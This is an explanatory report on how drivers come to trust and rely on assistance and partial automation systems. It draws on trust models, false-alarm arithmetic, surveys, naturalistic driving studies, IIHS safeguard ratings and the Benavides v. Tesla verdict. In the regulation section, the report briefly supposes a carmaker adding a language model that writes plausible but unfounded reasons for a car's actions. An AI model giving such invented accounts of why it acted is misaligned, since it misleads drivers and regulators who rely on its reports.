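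It is also unclear which parts of a car those rules will cover. They would apply to AI that is a "safety component", which the Act defines as a component that performs a safety function or endangers people if it fails. EU machinery law uses a narrower definition that excludes parts the product needs in order to work. Fernández Llorca et al. think this narrower definition would fit self-driving cars badly, because nearly everything that makes them safe is also necessary for them to drive. AEB should count under either definition, because it performs a safety function and the car can drive without it.

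The vehicle approval rules deal mainly with how a car performs. Authorities approve a car before sale, can retest cars already on the market and, for fully automated vehicles, receive reports on safety in use. Rules on data recorders help investigators reconstruct a crash. None of the rules that Fernández Llorca et al. describe requires a car to give its driver a reason for each action. The researchers call for clear standards on what cars should explain and why, and say it is unclear how regulators would set minimum requirements.

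If regulators required a reason for every action, a carmaker could easily comply by adding a language model that writes plausible sentences. A more useful rule would require evidence that the reasons reflect why the system acted, for example from replaying recorded scenes with the named object removed to see whether the action changes. For systems that a driver supervises, the rule would also require a test of whether the explanations help the driver take over better.

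## How use changes trust and attention

A system's name and explanations shape what a driver expects from it. After a few weeks, the driver also has hundreds of miles of experience with the system, mostly from trips on which nothing went wrong.

### How trust moves with experience

A simple model shows how trust might change from one drive to the next:

new trust = old trust + a × (experience − old trust)

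Trust runs from 0 to 1. Experience is 1 if the system worked well on a drive and 0 if it did something wrong. Each drive closes a share, a, of the gap between trust and experience. If trust starts at 0.5 and a is 0.4, one good drive raises trust to 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7. Trust reaches 0.82 after two good drives and 0.96 after five.

Real drivers' trust roughly follows this curve. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), a review, describes a study by Beggiato and colleagues in which 15 people used adaptive cruise control for the first time and drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and was stable from the fifth. An a of about 0.4 fits this pattern, because five steps that each close 40% of the remaining gap close 92% of the original gap.

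The value of a is probably larger after a failure, as the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues suggest. If it is 0.8, one bad drive lowers trust from 0.96 to 0.19, and trust takes six good drives to recover. These values are invented, and trust never fell substantially in Beggiato and colleagues' study.

If a function fails on one drive in five, modelled trust averages 0.67 in the long run, which is below the function's 80% success rate. If it fails on one drive in 1,000, or about once in two years of commuting, trust averages 0.998. The formula does not account for how serious a failure is, and a driver who has never had a serious one can easily overlook this too. A lane function that tugs at the wheel every week may lose a driver's trust, while a partial automation system that fails to react to a stopped lorry once in several years keeps nearly all of it.

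Reading the manual seems to do little to keep drivers aware of a system's limitations. Participants in Beggiato and colleagues' study had read the section on adaptive cruise control, but limitations they did not meet on the road dropped out of their mental model of the system. *Trust in automated vehicles* therefore proposes measuring experience by the range of situations a driver has met, not by distance. A driver who has covered ten thousand miles on dry motorways may still know little about how the system handles a wet roundabout.

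More use does not always raise trust. MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025), a report for the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, describes a survey of car owners by DeGuzman and Donmez. Trust in adaptive cruise control was lower among owners who used it more often, and people with less trust thought they would be less likely to do other things while using it. Perhaps frequent users had seen it fail more often. The survey found no such link for lane keeping.

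### What measured models add

The simple formula does not account for road conditions. In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) fitted a richer model to data from 16 people in a driving simulator. The participants followed a city route with several construction zones and could switch Level 3 automation on and off. At some junctions the simulation paused, and they rated their trust, the risk of an accident and their mental workload from 0 to 100.

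The equation for trust is:

next trust = A × current trust + B × construction + C

Construction is 1 inside a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. The simple formula can be written in the same form, as (1 − a) × old trust + a × experience, so A corresponds to 1 − a, while B and C set the level towards which trust moves. If B is negative, trust falls in construction zones even when the car handles them perfectly.

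The model uses the same kind of equation for perceived risk and workload. The model driver has a personal threshold for each of the three variables, and uses the automation if trust is above its threshold, perceived risk is below its threshold, or workload is above its threshold. With a trust threshold of 0.6, for example, trust could fall from 0.9 to 0.65 without changing what the driver does, and a further drop to 0.59 could make the driver take over. This is one reason reliance is a crude measure of trust.

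Trust, perceived risk or both explained when most participants switched the automation on and off. Workload mattered for only one participant, probably because nobody had anything to do besides driving. Trust also changed faster in some people than in others, so a car would have to be calibrated to its driver to predict that driver's behavior. About eight minutes of driving may be enough to do this.

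The model described several participants well, but not all of them, and Jeevanandam and Jain tested it on the same drives they had used to fit it. Their automation never made a mistake, so the study can't show whether failures change trust faster than successes do, which is the most important question for a supervising driver.

### Why accurate warnings can annoy

Suppose a collision warning system judges 10,000 events, such as a car slowing ahead or a van parked on a bend, and only one of them is a real hazard. The system detects 99% of real hazards and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of harmless events:

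real warnings = 1 × 0.99 = 0.99

false warnings = 9,999 × 0.001 ≈ 10

share of warnings that are real = 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 10) ≈ 9%

The system judges 99.9% of events correctly, but ten out of eleven of its warnings are false. Hazards are so rare that even a tiny error rate on harmless events produces more false warnings than true ones.

| Hazards detected | False alarms per harmless event | Share of warnings that are real |
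|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 47% |

Reducing false alarms changes the driver's experience far more than better detection, which hardly affects it. But designers usually reduce false alarms by making the system wait for stronger evidence, which causes it to miss more hazards. Most drivers would probably trust the system in the last row more than the one in the first row, even though it misses ten times as many hazards.

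Correct warnings can be annoying too, because the driver has usually seen the hazard already. If the driver in this example notices 99 of every 100 hazards without help, only about one warning in 1,100 is about a hazard the driver would have missed.

For *Driver trust in five driver assistance technologies following real-world use* (2017), Kidd, Cicchino and colleagues lent 54 people one of four new car models for up to several weeks. The drivers covered 33,584 miles and reported a forward collision warning on 26% of the days they logged. At the crash rates in PARTS's mileage data, the drivers together would have had less than a 1% chance of a police-reported crash into the vehicle ahead over that distance, even without automatic braking. So almost none of the warnings could have prevented such a crash, although some may have made a driver brake earlier.

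The Honda gave a warning on 70% of the days and the other three models on 10% to 18%. The simple model predicts that the Honda's drivers would trust collision warnings less, but Kidd and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between the cars. They could have missed a real difference because there were so few drivers per car. People may also find a warning tiresome and still believe it would work when they needed it.

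### Which functions drivers switch off

For the FIA report, MdynamiX and Kempten University in Germany collected 13,374 survey responses from European drivers. Adaptive cruise control did much better than lane keeping:

| | Adaptive cruise control | Lane keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1–5) | 4.04 | 3.23 |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.76 | 2.80 |
| Drivers who switch it off | 12.8% | 30.7% |

About 69% of drivers used adaptive cruise control often or always, while around 30% did not use lane keeping at all. The most common reason for switching off lane keeping was unpleasant interventions (54%), followed by poor reliability (33%) and unpleasant warnings (28%). An unwanted pull on the wheel is a kind of false alarm that the driver has to steer against.

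Drivers switch on adaptive cruise control when they want it and can see what it is doing the whole time. But lane keeping acts without the driver asking, for instance when someone moves over to give a cyclist more room. Drivers rated lane keeping worst on country roads, where the share of dissatisfied drivers exceeded the share of completely satisfied ones by 24 percentage points, compared with 7.5 points on motorways.

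MdynamiX thinks drivers lose safety when they switch lane keeping off, since many serious crashes happen on country roads. How much they lose depends on how well the function works. The studies in MdynamiX's literature review mostly found that it prevents 20% to 35% of relevant crashes, but PARTS found about 5%. Even if 30% of the drivers PARTS studied had switched it off, it would prevent only about 7% with everyone using it, so a driver who turns off an irritating lane function may lose very little safety.

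About 84% of the responses came from Germany and Austria, so the survey does not represent Europe as a whole well. But Kidd and colleagues found the same order among American drivers. On a trust scale from −2 to +2, active lane keeping scored 0.20, the lowest of five functions, and adaptive cruise control scored 0.67.

By contrast, Carscoops' *One In Five Drivers Switches Off The Safety Tech* reports a British survey in which 25.9% of drivers whose cars had adaptive cruise control never used it, and nearly 18% avoided lane keeping. The survey covered 1,350 motorists and was carried out for a car dealership group in summer 2026. Adaptive cruise control stays off until the driver presses a button, so drivers who never use it don't necessarily distrust it.

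More worryingly, 21.3% of these drivers said they disable automatic emergency braking (AEB), which does prevent many crashes. In Mueller's check of cars at American dealerships, only 7% had it switched off. British drivers may disable it more often, or some may have answered yes because they had switched it off once. Inspecting cars at British garages would settle this better than another survey.

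### How over-trust can cancel the benefit

Drivers lose the benefit of a useful function when they switch it off, but with partial automation they can also lose it while the system is on.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unaided driver meets 1,000 hazards and fails to deal with 10 of them. A partial automation system handles 950 and leaves 50 to the driver. If the driver is as alert as before and misses 1% of those 50, the average is 0.5 failures per 1,000 hazards, one-twentieth of the unaided rate. If the driver is less alert and misses 20% of them, there are 10 failures, the same as without the system.

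| Share of the remaining 50 hazards that the driver misses | Failures per 1,000 hazards |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 |
| 5% | 2.5 |
| 20% | 10 |
| 40% | 20 |

The break-even point is the unaided driver's failure rate divided by the system's:

1% ÷ 5% = 20%

If the system handled 980 hazards, the driver could miss half of the rest before the benefit disappeared. If it handled 990, the driver could be asleep and the pair would do no worse than the driver alone. A better system therefore allows more inattention, and it also encourages more because the driver has fewer failures to learn from. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how more reliable automation makes it harder for people to do the tasks left to them, which she counted among the "ironies of automation". *Trust in automated vehicles* applies her idea to cars.

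The first row probably overstates how well an alert driver performs, since people and systems both do worse in the dark. If an alert driver misses 5% of the remaining hazards, the improvement is at most fourfold.

### What drivers do on the road

For *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) lent 29 people a Volvo S90 for four weeks to find out how far real drivers relax. The car's partial automation system, Pilot Assist, required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. The researchers looked at how often drivers took both hands off, or used their eyes and hands for something else, such as a phone or food.

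All three groups of drivers were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it. In the first two groups, of ten people each, the odds of distraction or hands-free driving with the system on were higher in the second fortnight than in the first. The third group, of nine people, hardly changed, because its members were so distracted from the start. When Pilot Assist was on, these drivers spent more than 30% of their time doing something other than driving, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024).

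The third group did not do best, even though Volvo had improved the car's attention reminders before that group began. The researchers had also started to recruit people who drove a lot on highways, where the system works well, and those drivers may have come to trust it within days. The groups were too small and too different to show whether the new reminders helped.

Whether 30% is enough to cancel the benefit depends mostly on how many hazards a distracted driver misses, which the Volvo study did not measure. In the example of the 50 remaining hazards, suppose the driver is busy 30% of the time and misses 1% of the hazards that arise at other times. If the driver misses two-thirds of the hazards that arise while busy, they miss 21% of hazards overall and the benefit is gone. If they miss only a fifth, the overall rate is about 7%, and the driver and system together still have two-thirds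 fewer failures than the driver alone.

A second study followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. IIHS reports that they covered a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. About half of these warnings were in effect false alarms, because the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but the car checked only for steering force and did not detect enough of it.

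| | Change from the first week to the fourth |
|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 26% more |
| Warnings that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 64% fewer |

Video showed that, as the weeks passed, the drivers more often looked away from the road, did other things and took both hands off the wheel around the time of a reminder. They had learned to satisfy the reminder quickly and then go back to what they were doing. Fewer warnings escalated as a result, which on its own would have made the drivers seem more careful.

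An average can also hide the drivers who ignore warnings most often. One person accounted for 12 of the 16 times a driver ignored the warnings until Autopilot locked them out.

### Evidence that attention holds up

Drivers tend to use partial automation on easy roads, where they would also be more willing to pick up a phone while driving manually. Researchers who compare automated miles with manual miles could therefore blame the automation for distraction that the easy road caused.

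Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*. They gave 30 commuters near Salt Lake City a partially automated car for six to eight weeks and told them not to use the automation on one randomly chosen day each week. The researchers then coded 297 hours of video from interstate highways. They put strips of tape over the screen so that coders couldn't see whether the automation was on while recording the driver's behaviour.

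Drivers used phones, radios and screens more with the automation on than when they chose to drive manually, but not significantly more than on days when they had to drive manually throughout. Signs of fatigue followed the same pattern. Only radio listening was more common with automation than in either kind of manual driving.

This is the best evidence that partial automation does not always make drivers less attentive. The comparison is slightly biased against the automation, because the manual days included the difficult stretches where people leave their phones alone. Drivers also used the automation less in heavy traffic, bad weather and roadworks, which suggests they had some idea of where it was likely to work poorly.

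The study also helps explain the rising distraction in the Volvo study. Texting was rare in the first week and much more common afterwards, and Cooper and colleagues found no significant difference in this change between automated and manual driving. Distraction may have increased in both studies partly because people got used to a borrowed car with cameras in it.

The evidence is still mixed. Among drivers who received any attention warnings, the warnings became more frequent over the weeks. The coders recorded what drivers were doing but not where they looked, so the study cannot show whether people with nothing in their hands were watching the road. A sample of 30 could also be too small to detect a moderate effect. These drivers had more preparation than almost any customer gets, including an hour of practice on the road with someone giving feedback.

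Drivers' own accounts are more favourable than the video. In *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, an online questionnaire, people who drove such cars said they monitored the car's performance most of the time, and that they did other things more often when the automation was on. The video is better evidence because someone who has looked at a phone for six seconds may not remember it as a lapse.

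### Monitoring the driver

If drivers cannot be relied on to watch the road, the car can monitor their attention. In *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), IIHS rated the safeguards of only one of 14 systems acceptable, with two marginal and 11 poor.

For top marks, a car has to track both the driver's gaze and hands. Once the driver stops paying attention, it has to give two kinds of warning, such as a sound and a message, within 10 seconds. It has to add a third kind or start an emergency slowdown within 20 seconds. Lexus's Teammate gave its first warnings after four seconds and began to slow the car after 16. Seven systems did not give two kinds of warning within 15 seconds.

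Even the 10-second standard is generous, since a car at 70 mph covers more than 300 m in that time. The monitor that Nkusi and colleagues built to follow current rules gave its warning after five seconds.

The overall rating is a poor guide to how well a car watches its driver, because IIHS also scores other safeguards. One is whether the automation works with seat belts undone or AEB switched off, which appears as "safety features" in this selection from IIHS's *partial automation safeguards*:

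| System | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Safety features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Good |
| GM Super Cruise | Marginal | Poor | Good | Good |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | Marginal | Marginal | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Ford BlueCruise | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Poor |
| Tesla Autopilot (2023 software) | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |

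Ford's system was better at monitoring the driver than every system with a higher overall rating. Its overall rating was poor mainly because its safety features scored badly. For a buyer worried mainly about inattention, the separate scores are more useful than the overall rating.

The ratings are also getting old. IIHS expected rapid improvement, but in January 2026 its page still listed only the original 14 systems, in cars no newer than the 2024 model year. Tesla's entries are for software that predates its December 2023 recall. Many cars on sale now may deserve better or worse ratings.

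IIHS also wants drivers to be able to steer a little without switching the automation off, so that they stay physically involved. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) offers some support. Its 24 participants used a simulator in which the automation silently steered towards a motorcyclist unless they intervened. They felt less in control when the automation resisted their steering and preferred gentle guidance that matched their intentions. The researchers call their evidence preliminary, and drivers who feel in control may still fail to avoid the motorcyclist.

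Reminders clearly change behaviour, but they don't necessarily make drivers more attentive. Drivers in the Tesla study responded to reminders within about three seconds on average, but their attention to the road got worse. A camera that tracks the eyes should be harder to fool than a sensor in the steering wheel, though it cannot detect whether a driver who is looking ahead is thinking about the road. It can also raise false alarms, and a driver who gets one every few miles will soon treat it as a nuisance. Carmakers should therefore judge a monitor by how long drivers look away and how they react to a hazard, not by how many warnings escalate.

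### Training on limits or on responsibility

Few drivers get much training. In the FIA survey, 58% had worked out their car's functions without instructions. In another survey that MdynamiX describes, a third of drivers had received some instruction from the dealer, usually for less than ten minutes, and 7.7% had taken a course.

Some training teaches drivers about the system's limits, such as trouble with faded lane markings or stationary vehicles. Calibrated trust seems to require this knowledge, and the training probably works at first. In DeGuzman and Donmez's survey, knowledge of specific capabilities was related to trust among people who had never used the system, but it had no significant influence among owners. Owners also understood the limits no better than non-owners, and both groups overestimated the systems more often than they underestimated them.

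The survey compared different people at one time, so it does not prove that experience makes drivers forget what they have learned. But it fits Beggiato and colleagues' finding that drivers forget limits they never encounter. A list of limits can also mislead, because no list covers every situation in which a trained network fails. A driver who memorises six such situations may conclude that it is safe to look away in all the others.

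The other kind of training teaches drivers that they are responsible for watching the road at all times, whatever the system can do. This lesson is much shorter, stays true after a software update, and covers failures that nobody has discovered yet. Its weakness is that most drivers have already heard it. The participants in the Tesla study got a reminder every three miles and still looked away more as time went on. Watching a machine that almost never fails is tedious, even for drivers who know it is their duty.

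For partial automation, it seems better to teach drivers about their responsibility first, using a few of the system's limits to show why it matters. Practice probably helps more than explaining either one. The drivers in Cooper and colleagues' study had instruction and supervised practice, and their attention held up relatively well, although the study had no untrained group for comparison. A short simulator session in which the system fails without warning would give drivers experience they don't get from years of smooth commuting.

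Drivers may need training that raises their trust in lane keeping. In the FIA survey, drivers who felt very familiar with it rated their satisfaction at 3.49 out of 5, while those who did not feel familiar rated it at 1.80. Danish drivers, whose motoring club explains driver assistance to them, trusted and used it more than drivers in other countries. These differences may have other causes, since people who like a function may take more trouble to learn about it, and Denmark also has good roads. Still, drivers who understand why the wheel moved are less likely to switch the function off. Training that aims to raise trust in driver assistance generally would help with lane keeping but could do harm with partial automation.

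### Reliance in court: *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured. These details are from *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网).

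In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had argued that McGee alone caused the crash because he was not looking at the road and was pressing the accelerator, which overrides the car's control of its speed.

The split matches the pattern of blame that Awad and colleagues found for shared mistakes. But the jury did not accept that the driver's duty to supervise cleared the carmaker. A company that sells a system that needs supervision may have to show that it took reasonable steps to get drivers to supervise it.

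Better monitoring might not have saved Benavides Leon. At 62 mph the car covered about 140 m in five seconds, so an alarm after that long would have helped only if McGee had looked down well before the junction. A system that did not work on roads with junctions would have avoided this problem, although it could not have stopped him from pressing the accelerator.

The verdict is also weak evidence about drivers in general, because it concerns one man's behaviour on one evening. But it may give carmakers a financial reason to act on over-trust when they see their customers looking away more each week, as the drivers in the Tesla study did.

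The strength of that reason depends partly on the appeal. On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argued that very large awards discourage useful innovation and that the trial court should have applied a limit in Florida law. That limit would cut the punitive damages from $200 million to about $129 million. A bill in the Florida Senate would have restricted punitive damages for makers of driver assistance, but it stalled in committee in March.
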